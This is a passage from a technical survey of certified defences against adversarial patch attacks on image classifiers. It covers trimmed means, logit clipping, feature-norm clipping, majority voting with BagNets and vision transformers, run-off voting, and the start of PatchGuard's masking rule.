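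A trimmed mean of $n$ values drops the $k$ largest and the $k$ smallest and averages the rest. If a patch corrupts at most $k$ values, the trimmed mean under attack lies between the mean of the $n - 2k$ lowest clean values and the mean of the $n - 2k$ highest. The prediction is safe if the lower limit for the true class is above the upper limit for every other class. Because $k$ must be at least the number of values the patch can corrupt, choosing it requires knowing the patch size.

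This rule also ignores that the corrupted locations are clustered together. Xiang and colleagues considered a one-sided variant, which deletes each class's highest-scoring locations wherever they are, as a possible defense against several patches. They expected it to certify fewer images than deleting a single window, because the true class loses more of its evidence.

The tests of such rules come from other problems. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) studies distributed learning in which a server combines updates from many computers, some of them malicious. It proves an error bound for the trimmed mean when fewer than half of the computers are malicious.

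The plain mean can still do better when the attackers can only falsify labels and the honest computers hold very different data. The locations in an image also differ widely, so trimming may discard honest evidence there too. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) builds a similar truncation into a network's layers to defend against attackers who may change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. It finds that the truncation must be combined with adversarial training to work well. No patch defence appears to have tested the median or the trimmed mean for combining local evidence.

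## Clipping: limiting how much each location can contribute

Clipping secures the ordinary classification head with a small change. The head still adds up the local logits, but first it forces each one into a fixed range $[a, b]$, raising values below $a$ to $a$ and lowering values above $b$ to $b$. In the earlier BagNet-17 example, the true class led by 1 point at each of 640 clean locations, and an attacker with 36 locations could still win. If all the clean logits lie between 0 and 15 and the head clips to that range, the clean scores stay the same, but the attacker can gain at most 36 × 15 = 540 points, which is not enough to cancel the lead of 640.

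### The certificate

Write $v_{i,c}$ for the clipped score that location $i$ gives to class $c$, and suppose that the patch corrupts a window $R$ of $k$ locations. At worst, each of these gives the true class $y$ a score of $a$ and a rival $c$ a score of $b$, so the true class is certain to win if

$$\sum_{i \notin R} \left(v_{i,y} - v_{i,c}\right) \;>\; k\,(b - a) \quad \text{for every window } R \text{ and every } c \neq y .$$

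This is Condition 3.2 with the range $[a, b]$ in place of 0 to 1. For a sum, the condition is also nearly exact, because if it fails for some window, filling that window with $a$ for the true class and $b$ for the rival produces a tie or a wrong label, though perhaps no real patch could produce those values.

The condition requires the lead outside the window, divided by the width of the range, to exceed $k$. Multiplying every score and both limits by ten leaves this ratio unchanged. A narrower range helps only if the lead shrinks by a smaller proportion than the range does.

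### Clipped BagNet

Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *Clipped BagNet*, applied this idea to the network with small receptive fields that Brendel and Bethge had built for interpretability. The weakness they set out to fix is BagNet's plain average, as Kurdenkova, Cherepnina and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of transformations on the success of adversarial attacks*, explain. Clipped BagNet passes each local logit $u$ through

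$$\tanh(0.05\,u - 1)$$

before summing. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 without reaching either, so this is a smooth form of clipping rather than a hard cut-off. A logit of 0 becomes −0.76, a logit of 20 becomes 0, 40 becomes 0.76 and 60 becomes 0.96. Beyond that the attacker gains almost nothing, since even a logit of a million adds less than 0.04 to what a logit of 60 already gives.

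The range has width 2, so the lead outside the window must exceed $2k$. Xiang and colleagues describe the original certificate as comparing the difference between the top two classes over the unaffected locations with $2k$. The count-only check for votes also used $2k$, but there the factor of 2 compensated for including locations that the patch might corrupt in the lead. In this certificate, the factor is the width of the range, and the lead already excludes the corrupted window. A count-only check on Clipped BagNet would need a total lead of $4k$.

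For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, the lead must exceed 72. A location where the true class has a logit of 40 and the rival has 0 contributes about 1.52, so 48 such locations out of the 640 outside the window are enough if the rest are neutral. A lead of 1 point at each of the 640 locations adds up to at most 32 after clipping, because the curve's slope never exceeds 0.05. That is too little for certification, although clipping to the hard range of 0 to 15 certified the same image. The shape of the clipping function thus affects which images pass, and this one suits images with a fair number of very confident locations.

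It also costs some clean accuracy: Xiang and colleagues measured 49.5% for Clipped BagNet on ImageNet, against 56.5% for BagNet without clipping.

### Where to put the ceiling

With the floor at 0, the defender's main choice is the ceiling $b$, which can be set too high or too low. For example, suppose a map has 130 locations and a patch can corrupt 4 of them. Thirty locations lie on the object and give the true class 40 points each. The other hundred lie on the background and give a rival class 2 points each. Without clipping, the true class wins by 1,200 to 200. The most damaging window covers four locations on the object, leaving 26 object locations uncorrupted.

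| Ceiling | Clean totals (true class, rival) | Lead outside the worst window | Lead required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150, 200 | −70 | 20 | wrong label |
| 8 | 240, 200 | 8 | 32 | right label, no certificate |
| 15 | 450, 200 | 190 | 60 | certificate |
| 250 | 1,200, 200 | 840 | 1,000 | right label, no certificate |

A very high ceiling doesn't change the clean scores, but it lets the attacker add too much at four locations. A very low ceiling limits the attacker, but it also cuts the strong evidence from the object to little more than the weak evidence from the background, which covers more locations. In this example, any ceiling between about 9.1 and 210 works. The working range varies across real images, and some have none, but the defender has to choose one ceiling for all of them.

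Xiang and colleagues measured the clean-accuracy side of this choice by clipping the local logits of ordinary trained networks that had no other defence:

| Dataset | Network | No clipping | Floor 0, no ceiling | 0 to 50 | 0 to 15 | 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNette | ResNet-50 | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| ImageNette | BagNet-33 | 97.2% | 97.1% | 97.0% | 95.8% | 94.1% |
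| ImageNette | BagNet-17 | 95.9% | 95.5% | 94.7% | 92.3% | 87.9% |
| ImageNette | BagNet-9 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 91.4% | 85.4% | 73.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 97.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 96.7% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | BagNet-33 | 91.3% | 90.8% | 89.3% | 87.1% | 84.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | BagNet-17 | 85.4% | 85.2% | 83.2% | 73.3% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | BagNet-9 | 76.4% | 75.8% | 75.1% | 66.3% | 57.1% |

For BagNet-17 and a 32-pixel patch, clipping ceilings of 50, 15 and 5 require leads of 1,800, 540 and 180, respectively. Lowering the ceiling from 50 to 5 also reduces BagNet-17's clean accuracy on ImageNette by about 7 points.

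A low ceiling reduces accuracy more in networks with smaller receptive fields. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to how many local predictions are correct. In a BagNet with small receptive fields, only a few are correct, and they need large logits to outweigh the rest, which a low ceiling prevents. Clipping barely affects ResNet-50's accuracy, because its receptive fields span the whole image and most of its local predictions on ImageNette are correct. However, a patch can reach every location in ResNet-50, so no ceiling gives it a certificate.

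The effect is stronger on CIFAR-10, where a ceiling of 15 lowers BagNet-17's accuracy by 12 points, compared with less than 4 on ImageNette. CIFAR-10 images are enlarged sixfold, so a receptive field 17 pixels wide covers only about 3 by 3 original pixels. This is a slightly larger share of the image than on ImageNette, but it contains so little detail that most local predictions are wrong, and a person could not recognise most of these fragments either.

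Kurdenkova and colleagues found a related problem with photographs of normal size. They darkened, rotated and rescaled images from ten ImageNet classes, and added noise, to imitate what happens to a printed patch in front of a camera. BagNet models, including Clipped BagNet with 33-pixel receptive fields, performed poorly on the degraded images. Neither experiment isolates the cause, but both fit the idea that a small fragment quickly becomes useless once it loses detail.

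The ceiling tests report only clean accuracy, so they do not show which ceiling certifies the most images. They also used networks trained without a ceiling. A network trained with one might spread its evidence over more locations, in which case the table overstates the loss in clean accuracy.

Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert includes clipping in training. It reduces each score to 0 or 1, the most extreme form of clipping, and replaces the jump with a smooth curve when computing gradients. Their slides present the absence of a clipping threshold as an advantage of training the whole system together. The scale of a network's logits depends on how it was trained, so a ceiling that suits one BagNet may not suit another, and a defender who clips after training has to tune the ceiling for each network.

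If certificates are not the goal, the ceiling can be set at the largest logit found on clean images. Xiang and colleagues point out that this would leave clean accuracy unchanged and still weaken patches that rely on abnormal values. Such a ceiling is usually a poor choice for certification, because one unusually confident location in the dataset would determine how large a lead every image needs.

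### Why negative evidence goes to zero

An attacker can also change the prediction by lowering the true class's score. Without a lower limit, one corrupted location could subtract a million points from the true class, even if the points it could add to a rival were capped. The certificate therefore depends on the lower limit $a$ as well as the upper limit $b$, and moving $a$ further below zero increases the required lead. Clipping to between −15 and 15 requires twice the lead that clipping to between 0 and 15 does.

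In the table, setting the floor at 0 without a ceiling lowers clean accuracy by at most 0.6 points across the eight cases, and two of them show no loss. The floor discards some useful evidence, such as a fragment of fur's negative logit for "garbage truck", but the same fragment usually gives positive evidence for some animal, and the sum keeps that part. PatchGuard, by Xiang and colleagues, accordingly clips negative logits to zero by default. It has no ceiling and uses masking to handle large positive values. The floor does not affect confidences and votes, which already lie between 0 and 1.

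A floor alone is enough when the defender needs only a lower bound on a class's score. Xiang and Mittal do this in DetectorGuard, where setting every feature the patch can reach to zero gives the lowest logit an attacker could cause.

Clipped BagNet has no floor at 0, but its clipping function has a similar effect. It maps a logit of 0 to −0.76, so lowering the true class's logit from 0 without limit reduces its clipped value by at most 0.24, whereas raising a rival's logit from 0 can add up to 1.76. The certificate does not account for this asymmetry and allows for a change of 2, the full width of the range, at every corrupted location.

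### Clipping feature norms inside the network

A different defence goes by a similar name. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Against Universal Adversarial Patches by Clipping Feature Norms*, clip the length of the feature vectors inside an ordinary network such as ResNet-50, without shrinking its receptive fields. If $f_i$ is the vector at location $i$ and $\bar{f}$ is the average length of all the vectors on that map, the clipped vector is

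$$g_i = \frac{f_i}{\lVert f_i \rVert}\, \min\!\left(\lVert f_i \rVert,\; \alpha \bar{f}\right) .$$

Clipping shortens any vector longer than $\alpha$ times the average length to that limit, keeping its direction, and leaves shorter vectors unchanged. The best values of $\alpha$ for ResNet-50 were between 1.0 and 1.1, so clipping shortens nearly every vector of above-average length, including many on clean images. It follows each block of layers and adds about 5% to the computation. It has no weights to train, but the defender has to run through the training data again to adjust the network's normalisation statistics.

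Pixels within a receptive field have uneven influence, so a patch's effect on the feature map falls off roughly like a bell curve. To dominate the average from a few locations, the patch has to create very long vectors there. From this, Yu and colleagues estimated that the largest change should be at least 2.2 times the average length of a clean vector, which held for 99.2% of the images they tested. The effect also builds up with depth, with the ratio averaging 1.05 in an early group of layers and 3.39 in the last. This is a good reason to clip throughout the network instead of only at the end.

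They optimised the patches against the clipped network itself, so the attacks were adaptive. On ImageNet with $\alpha = 1.1$, ResNet-50's clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.3%, while its accuracy under Brown and colleagues' attack rose from 0.3% to 59.6%. Results for Inception-V3 were nearly the same. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack rose from 28.1% to 54.7%, and to 68.0% when clipping was combined with adversarial training, in which the network also learns from attacked images.

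For an ordinary network these are large gains with a small downside, but they were measured only under particular attacks. A patch can influence the whole feature map, so no part of the map is certain to be clean and could serve as the basis for a proof. The limit on each vector also depends on the average vector length, which the attacker can raise.

Most of these tests also used universal patches. When Yu and colleagues optimised a patch for each image separately, accuracy under attack fell from 58.3% to 50.6% (apparently with $\alpha = 1.0$, since the baseline matches). The lower figure is more relevant to a comparison with certified defences, because their threat model allows the attacker to see the image. Elongated patches also reduced accuracy, to 55.4% for one four times as wide as it was high.

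Later tests by other groups have been less favourable. In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) compared feature norm clipping with their own defence, which uses an image-generating model to find and repaint the patch. They ran adaptive attacks of 100 steps on 512 ImageNet images that the undefended network classified correctly. A longer paper on the same defence, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), reports that norm clipping had respectable accuracy under attack on Inception-v3 but lower accuracy on Swin-S, a vision transformer. The accuracy probably drops because Yu and colleagues designed the method for convolutional networks, and their argument about long vectors depends on how influence spreads through convolutions.

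The hardest test so far concerns person detectors, which draw a box around each person in an image. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, put patches on people in photographs and measured average precision, a score that reflects both missed people and false alarms and is 100% for a perfect detector. With patches of the usual size, the undefended detector scored 37.3%, while the one with norm clipping stayed above 53% even against patches optimised to beat it. They then enlarged the patches while keeping the number of adjustable pixels the same. At 1.5 times the original width, patches optimised against the clipped detector removed the benefit entirely. The clipped detector still scored above 60% against patches optimised for the undefended one, so testing with those alone would have made the defence look effective.

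In the same study, a simulated outfit covered in an optimised pattern reduced the clipped detector to 0.91% and the undefended one to 0.03%. With a random pattern, the clipped detector scored 89.05%. An outfit is far larger than the patches that any of the certificates above assume, so Clipped BagNet would guarantee nothing against it either. However, a defender using Clipped BagNet can calculate beforehand, for each test image, the patch size at which the guarantee ends, whereas it took new attacks to find the limits of norm clipping.

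## Majority voting: counting locations and ignoring their strength

Clipping becomes voting when the ceiling is very low. Suppose the head clips each local logit $u$ to between 0 and $b$ and then divides by $b$. Dividing by $b$ doesn't change the certificate, which depends only on the ratio of the lead to the width of the range. As $b$ shrinks towards 0, the result approaches 1 for every positive logit and stays at 0 for all others. Each location then gives each class a vote of 0 or 1, and the class with the most votes wins.

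Majority voting ignores how strongly each location supports a class, so the true class can lose. In the earlier example with 130 locations, the 30 on the object each gave the true class 40 points, and the 100 on the background each gave a rival 2 points. If every positive logit counts as a vote, the rival wins by 100 to 30. If only logits above 10 count, the background casts no votes and the true class wins by 30 to 0, which a patch that corrupts four locations cannot overturn. The result therefore depends on the condition for casting a vote. In the simplest version, each location votes for its highest-scoring class, however low the score.

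### The column theorem

Levine and Feizi proved the basic certificate for votes on ablations. The column version uses vertical bands $s$ pixels wide. Let $n_c(x)$ be the number of bands that vote for class $c$ on image $x$, and let $g(x)$ be the class with the most votes. Ties go to the class that comes first in a fixed order.

The theorem concerns a patch of $m$ by $m$ pixels. Suppose that

$$n_c(x) \;\ge\; n_{c'}(x) + \mathbf{1}[c > c'] + 2(m + s - 1) \quad \text{for every } c' \neq c ,$$

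where $\mathbf{1}[c > c']$ is 1 if $c$ comes after $c'$ in the order and 0 otherwise. Then $g(x') = c$ for every image $x'$ that differs from $x$ only inside one such patch.

The proof takes a few lines. The patch overlaps $k = m + s - 1$ bands, and every other band looks the same in $x$ and $x'$, so its votes are the same too. Each band contributes 0 or 1 to a class's total, so no total changes by more than $k$. Hence $n_c(x') \ge n_c(x) - k$ and $n_{c'}(x') \le n_{c'}(x) + k$. Subtracting the second from the first and using the assumption gives

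$$n_{c'}(x') + \mathbf{1}[c > c'] \;\le\; n_c(x') .$$

If $c'$ comes after $c$, this allows a tie, but $c$ wins ties against $c'$. If $c'$ comes before $c$, it puts $c$ at least one vote ahead. Either way $c'$ cannot win, and since this holds for every $c'$, the prediction is $c$. (The printed proof at one point awards a tie to the wrong class, a slip that does not affect the result.)

On CIFAR-10 with 4-pixel columns, a 5-pixel patch affects 8 of the 32 votes. Certification therefore requires the true class to lead by 16 votes, or by 17 over classes listed before it, because ties go to the class listed first. For example, a photograph of a dog might get 22 votes for "dog", 6 for "cat" and 4 for other classes. This lead of 16 is not enough, because CIFAR-10 lists cats before dogs. A patch that turned eight "dog" votes into "cat" votes would produce a 14–14 tie, and the prediction would be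 "cat". If the two labels were swapped, the prediction would be certified with the same counts. On ImageNet with 25-pixel columns, a 42-pixel patch affects 66 of the 299 votes, so the required lead is 132, or 44% of the votes.

Wider columns make each vote more accurate but also expose more votes to the patch. On CIFAR-10 images that Levine and Feizi set aside for tuning, the balance looked like this:

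| Column width (pixels) | Lead required, out of 32 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 72.6% | 50.9% |
| 4 | 16 | 84.0% | 58.1% |
| 11 | 30 | 92.3% | 45.1% |

In the last row, at a width of 11, the vote has to be almost unanimous, and surprisingly it is for 45% of images. The best width also seemed not to depend on the patch size, so a defender can train one network and compute certificates for several sizes. The count depends only on the patch's width, so column voting is weak against wide, flat patches.

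Despite its name, majority voting does not require a majority for the theorem to hold. Suppose the true class has 21 of the 32 votes and three others have 4, 4 and 3. The lead is 17, which is always enough for 4-pixel columns. Older smoothing methods, which estimate the votes from random samples, usually bound only the winner's share and assume that all the remaining votes go to one rival. Such a method would need more than 24 of the 32 votes here, so it would reject the image. Levine and Feizi got 50.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they sampled columns this way, and 57.4% with an exact count. Some of that difference comes from sampling error, which exact counting also removes.

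### Abstention and votes for several classes

Exact counts also give the defender more freedom over how a band votes. In Levine and Feizi's final version, the network converts its logits into confidences that sum to 1, and a band votes for every class whose confidence reaches a threshold $\theta$. If no class reaches it, the band abstains. With $\theta = 0.3$, a band can vote for at most three classes, since four would need a total confidence of at least 1.2. The proof still holds because it requires only that each band add 0 or 1 to each class's total.

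The two options serve different purposes. Abstention keeps uninformative bands from voting for an arbitrary class. Multiple votes may help when there are many similar classes and the right one is often second or third. The effect of the threshold varied greatly between datasets. MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in images of 28 by 28 pixels, benefited most:

| Dataset | Column width | Voting rule | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
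|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 | top class only | 72.8% | 19.2% |
| MNIST | 2 | threshold 0.3 | 96.8% | 53.2% |
| MNIST | 6 | top class only | 95.4% | 22.2% |
| MNIST | 6 | threshold 0.3 | 98.3% | 21.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | top class only | 83.7% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | threshold 0.3 | 84.0% | 58.1% |

When Levine and Feizi compare each rule at its own best width, the result rises from 22.2% to 53.2% on MNIST and from 57.4% to 58.1% on CIFAR-10. They suggest that the gain is larger on MNIST because many bands of an MNIST image are entirely black, while a band of a photograph always shows something.

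Black bands can greatly reduce the correct digit's lead if they vote instead of abstaining. Suppose a digit leaves eight pixel columns blank at the edges of the image. Because bands wrap round, these columns form one strip, and seven of the 28 two-pixel bands lie entirely inside it. If these seven all vote for the same wrong digit and the other 21 vote correctly, the lead is 14, barely above the 12 needed against a 5 by 5 patch. If the seven abstain, the lead is 21.

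The threshold makes almost no difference at a width of 6 pixels, probably because only three bands of that width fit inside the same strip. At a width of 9, it reduces certified accuracy from 17.3% to 8.2%. On MNIST, then, the threshold helps by making narrow columns usable, and narrow columns need a smaller lead.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi tried only threshold voting. Of the four thresholds they tested, 0.2 gave the highest certified accuracy, at 14.5%, and the others gave between 12.0% and 13.8%. The test used 1,000 images, so differences of this size could be due to chance, although a low threshold would make sense with a thousand classes.

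### Training a network to vote

Levine and Feizi train their network to classify single bands and add the vote and its threshold afterwards. Metzen and Yatsura wanted to train a network directly for the certificate. Their network, BagCert, produces all its votes in a single pass over the image. Its last layer is a step function that turns each local logit into 1 if it is at least 0 and into 0 otherwise. A location can therefore vote for several classes or for none, as a band can under Levine and Feizi's threshold.

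A step function prevents the network from learning. Training adjusts the weights using gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would change the loss, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. A step function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is zero and doesn't show how to adjust the weights.

BagCert therefore uses the step when it computes votes, but replaces its gradient with that of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve from 0 to 1:

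$$\sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-u}}, \qquad \sigma'(u) = \sigma(u)\,(1 - \sigma(u)) .$$

This gradient is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and falls below 0.02 at logits of 4 and −4, so training acts mainly on locations that are close to changing their vote.

The loss comes from the count-only certificate. Let $L$ be the true class's smallest lead over any rival, and let $N$ be the number of locations. The image has a certificate against a patch that corrupts $k$ locations if $L > 2k$. Metzen and Yatsura did not want to fix the patch size before training, so they assumed that $k$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum $K$. For a lead of at least 0, the share of these values for which the certificate fails is

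$$1 - \frac{\min(L,\, 2K)}{2K} .$$

Minimising this share amounts to minimising

$$-\min\!\left(\frac{L}{N},\, M\right), \qquad M = \frac{2K}{N} .$$

The loss falls as the lead grows, until the lead reaches a fraction $M$ of all locations, and then stops falling. When the lead is negative, the true share of failures stays at 1 however bad the prediction is, but the loss still falls as the lead rises, so training can correct images that the network gets wrong.

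The best CIFAR-10 model had a receptive field of 7 pixels, $M = 0.5$ and 32 by 32 locations. This $M$ corresponds to a lead of 512 votes, or $K = 256$, the number of locations in the 16 by 16 window that a 10 by 10 patch can corrupt. The model was thus trained for much larger patches than the 5 by 5 ones in the main test. Smaller values of $M$ generally gave higher clean accuracy, because training could stop widening the lead sooner.

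Because ImageNet has so many classes, training with the loss alone tended to settle on nearly constant scores at every location. Metzen and Yatsura added a second term that rewards a large gap between the totals of the top two classes.

Any output between 0 and 1 would allow the same kind of certificate as the step function. Metzen and Yatsura compared the step function with two smooth alternatives, training each version five times from different random starting points. All five runs with the step function reached high clean and certified accuracy. Softmax, which makes the scores at each location add up to 1, was equally reliable but less accurate. They attribute the lower accuracy to this constraint, which they consider too strict for a small fragment that could belong to several classes. With a plain sigmoid, one run nearly matched the step function, while the other four became unstable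 and ended at chance level. They concede that more tuning might have fixed the sigmoid, so the test shows that the step function is easier to train, but not that it is the best possible output.

BagCert took 43 seconds to certify 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 788 seconds for voting on blocks. Voting on columns took 28 seconds, because it classifies only 32 bands per image and used a network with about a quarter as many weights. A single pass therefore saves the most time when the alternative is voting on blocks or when the images are large.

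Metzen and Yatsura found that BagCert and voting on blocks had almost the same balance of clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 when both used the count-only certificate, despite their different architectures and training. They suggested that both methods might be close to the best this certificate allows, but later results with better networks make that doubtful.

### Vision transformers as voters

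Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, kept Levine and Feizi's column voting and count-only certificate but used a vision transformer to classify the bands. A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and turns each into a vector called a token, which also records the square's position. Its layers exchange information between all tokens. A convolutional network passes information only between neighbours, so it has to process large areas of hidden pixels in an ablated image.

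Tokens also save computation, because the network can drop the token for any square that is completely hidden. The remaining tokens still carry their positions. A 224-pixel image with 16-pixel squares has 14 columns of tokens, and a visible band 19 pixels wide touches only two or three of them. The network can skip the rest with almost no effect on its accuracy. To save more time, Salman and colleagues tried using only every tenth band.

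The table gives their ImageNet results for a 32-by-32-pixel patch, which covers about 2% of the image. ViT-S is a transformer about the same size as ResNet-50, and ViT-B is about four times as large.

| Network | Column width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Seconds per 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | – | 76.1% | – | 0.67 |
| ViT-B, undefended | – | 81.8% | – | 0.95 |
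| ResNet-50 | 19 | 51.5% | 18.3% | 149.5 |
| ViT-S | 19 | 63.5% | 31.6% | 14.0 |
| ViT-B | 19 | 69.3% | 38.3% | 31.5 |
| ViT-B | 37 | 73.2% | 38.2% | 58.7 |
| ViT-B, every tenth band | 19 | 68.3% | 36.9% | 3.2 |

In 2021 these were large improvements. The highest certified accuracy that Salman and colleagues found in earlier work was 26%, for a defence with 55% clean accuracy. Comparing ResNet-50 with ViT-S gives the fairest measure of the transformer's contribution, because the two networks are similar in size and use the same voting rule. Switching from ResNet-50 to ViT-S added 13 points of certified accuracy on ImageNet and about 5 on CIFAR-10.

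Comparing the transformers with Levine and Feizi's published results would exaggerate the gain, because their ResNet-50 had overfitted to the ablated training images. Salman and colleagues raised the ResNet-50's certified accuracy from 14.0% to 18.3% by stopping training earlier and making a few other changes to the set-up, without changing the architecture.

Widening the columns from 19 to 37 pixels raises the required lead from 100 to 136 of the 224 votes, yet certified accuracy hardly changes. The wider columns must have produced enough additional correct votes to offset the higher requirement. Levine and Feizi had found a steep trade-off between clean and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, so their choice of width for ImageNet may have reduced clean accuracy without improving certified accuracy.

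ViT-B using every tenth band takes about five times as long as an undefended ResNet-50, while Levine and Feizi's method takes more than 200 times as long. ViT-B's clean accuracy with this defence is still 13 points lower than without a defence.

### Which votes one patch can change together

Excluding combinations of corrupted votes that no single patch could cause can also improve a certificate without changing the networks. The location-aware condition does this for individual votes, and *A Majority Invariant Approach to Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) does it for whole groups of votes.

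MajorCert runs three versions of Levine and Feizi's defence, with ablations that keep rows, columns and blocks respectively. Each version counts its own votes and returns one label, and MajorCert returns the most common of the three labels. The simplest certificate would require at least two versions to each certify the same label.

That requirement is stricter than necessary. Suppose all three versions return "cat". A patch near the top of the image could change the row version's result, and a patch on the left could change the column version's, but no single patch position can change both. Neither version has a certificate, so the simple test fails. Yet wherever the patch lies, at least two versions still return "cat", so the final answer cannot change.

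MajorCert checks this one patch position at a time. For each version, it lists the labels that version might return if the patch were there. These are the original label and every rival that could overtake it if all the affected votes went to that rival. MajorCert then checks every combination of one label from each list, and it certifies the image if the original answer wins in every combination at every position. The certificate is valid because any real attack produces one of these combinations. Some combinations may be impossible, since a single set of pixels would have to mislead two networks in specific ways at once, so the check can still reject safe images.

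On CIFAR-10 with a 5 by 5 patch, MajorCert reached 88.1% clean and 57.8% certified accuracy, compared with 84.2% and 57.1% for the single-version baseline. With a 2 by 2 patch, certified accuracy rose from 69.6% to 71.1%. Most of the benefit is in clean accuracy, as expected from combining three classifiers that make different mistakes. The method also has to classify 32 rows, 32 columns and 1,024 blocks, which is 34 times as many ablations as column voting alone. BagCert's location-aware check raised certified accuracy more, by about 3 points, with almost no extra computation.

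The same reasoning is more useful when a system returns a list of labels, as a shopping app does when it shows several products matching a photograph. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, give an example with 17 votes: 9 for "panda", 4 for "cat" and 4 for "dog". The patch can change three votes, all of them for "panda", which would leave "panda" with 6. "Panda" still stays in the top two, because raising both rivals to 6 would take four votes and the attacker controls only three. Comparing the labels in pairs misses this, because it counts the same three votes towards both "cat" and "dog", so that each could reach 7 and "panda" could fall to third place.

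CostCert computes the smallest number of extra votes that would push the true label off the list, and compares it with the number the patch controls. With patches 96 pixels wide on ImageNet, it certified up to 57.3% of images, while PatchGuard's pairwise check certified none. For a single label, the calculation reduces to the location-aware condition and offers no improvement. It also requires each ablation to cast exactly one vote, which Levine and Feizi's threshold rule does not guarantee, since a corrupted band could vote for both "cat" and "dog".

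### Run-off elections

In an ordinary vote, locations that choose neither the winner nor its closest rival don't affect the winner's lead. On ImageNet these could be most of the locations, and many may still contain useful evidence. For example, if "husky" is winning and "garage" is second, a location that votes for "wolf" may well have a much higher score for "husky" than for "garage".

A run-off uses this evidence. Rezaei and colleagues devised the rule in 2023 to defend against attacks on training data, and Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, applied it to attacks on pixels. The first round is an ordinary vote that selects two finalists. In the second round, each voter supports whichever finalist it scores higher, and the finalist with more votes wins.

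Hammoudeh and Lowd illustrate the rule with four voters and three classes. Ties go to the class with the lower number.

| Voter | Score for class 0 | Score for class 1 | Score for class 2 | First-round vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.8 | class 2 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | class 0 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 | class 0 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | class 1 |

Class 0 wins the ordinary vote with two votes, but an attacker who controls voter B can make class 1 win. With a run-off, the same attack puts classes 1 and 0 in the final. Voters B and D support class 1, while A and C support class 0, which wins the tie. The prediction stays correct because voter A, whose first choice was class 2, prefers class 0 to class 1. No single corrupted voter can change this result.

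The certificate has to cover two ways of attacking. The first is to make a rival win the final. Let $y$ be the winner and $z$ the other finalist. Write $V(a, b)$ for the first-round lead of class $a$ over class $b$, and $W(a, b)$ for its lead when every voter chooses between just those two, subtracting 1 from either if $b$ wins ties. A rival $c$ has to reach the final and also beat $y$ there, so the attacker must achieve the harder of the two. The prediction withstands at least

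$$r_1 = \min_{c \neq y} \, \max\left\{ \left\lfloor \frac{V(z, c)}{2} \right\rfloor, \left\lfloor \frac{W(y, c)}{2} \right\rfloor \right\}$$

corrupted voters, where the brackets mean rounding down. If $c$ is already the other finalist, only the second term matters.

The second way is to keep $y$ out of the final, for which two rivals must both overtake it in the first round. Moving one vote from $y$ to a rival reduces the lead over that rival by 2 and the lead over the other by 1. If the leads are $p$ and $q$, the number of corrupted votes that $y$ can withstand follows from

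$$d(p, q) = 1 + \min\{\, d(p-2,\, q-1),\; d(p-1,\, q-2) \,\} ,$$

and the count stops when one more vote could put both rivals ahead. Taking the worst pair of rivals gives $r_2$, and the certificate covers the smaller of $r_1$ and $r_2$.

Hammoudeh and Lowd divided the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image among 180 small networks that vote on the label. Each network sees only five or six pixels, spread across the image rather than grouped in a band or neighbourhood. Each pixel belongs to one network, so an attacker who changes 24 pixels corrupts at most 24 votes. Adjacent pixels go to different networks, so a 5 by 5 patch corrupts 25 votes. The certificate is therefore no stronger against a contiguous patch than against the same number of scattered pixels.

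The ordinary vote certified 37.8% of images against a 5 by 5 patch and 38.5% against any 24 changed pixels. The run-off certified 41.0% and 41.6%. Defences designed for patches do better on squares. Hammoudeh and Lowd list 57.7% for column voting and 60.0% for BagCert. But their own guarantee holds for 24 pixels in any arrangement, including several separate patches, even if the attacker also changed the same pixels throughout the training images. BagCert's certified accuracy drops to 43.1% for the least favourable 24-pixel rectangle, so the broader guarantee sacrifices little certified accuracy in that case. Clean accuracy is a greater weakness, at only 62.4% in a version with 115 networks, each of which receives more pixels than in the version with 180.

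The run-off's gain of about 3 points does not depend on this way of dividing the pixels. The rule changes only how the votes are combined and needs no retraining, so a defender could also use it with columns or with the locations of a BagNet. It might help more on ImageNet, where local votes spread over a thousand classes, but Hammoudeh and Lowd's image tests covered only MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each.

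## Masking: removing the most suspicious region before summing

Masking removes the evidence in one region and counts the rest at full strength, whereas clipping and voting limit what every location can contribute, including the clean locations that recognise the object best. PatchGuard, by Xiang and colleagues, introduced this rule as robust masking. For each class, the rule deletes the window that supports that class most strongly, because a patch that uses extreme values to change the prediction has to put them all in one window.

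### The algorithm

The rule starts from a map of class evidence, by default BagNet-17's local logits. The defender chooses a window size, such as 6 by 6 locations for a 32-pixel patch, and a threshold $T$ between 0 and 1. The rule then treats each class separately:

1. It raises all negative evidence for the class to zero.
2. It slides the window over the map and finds the position where the evidence adds up to the most.
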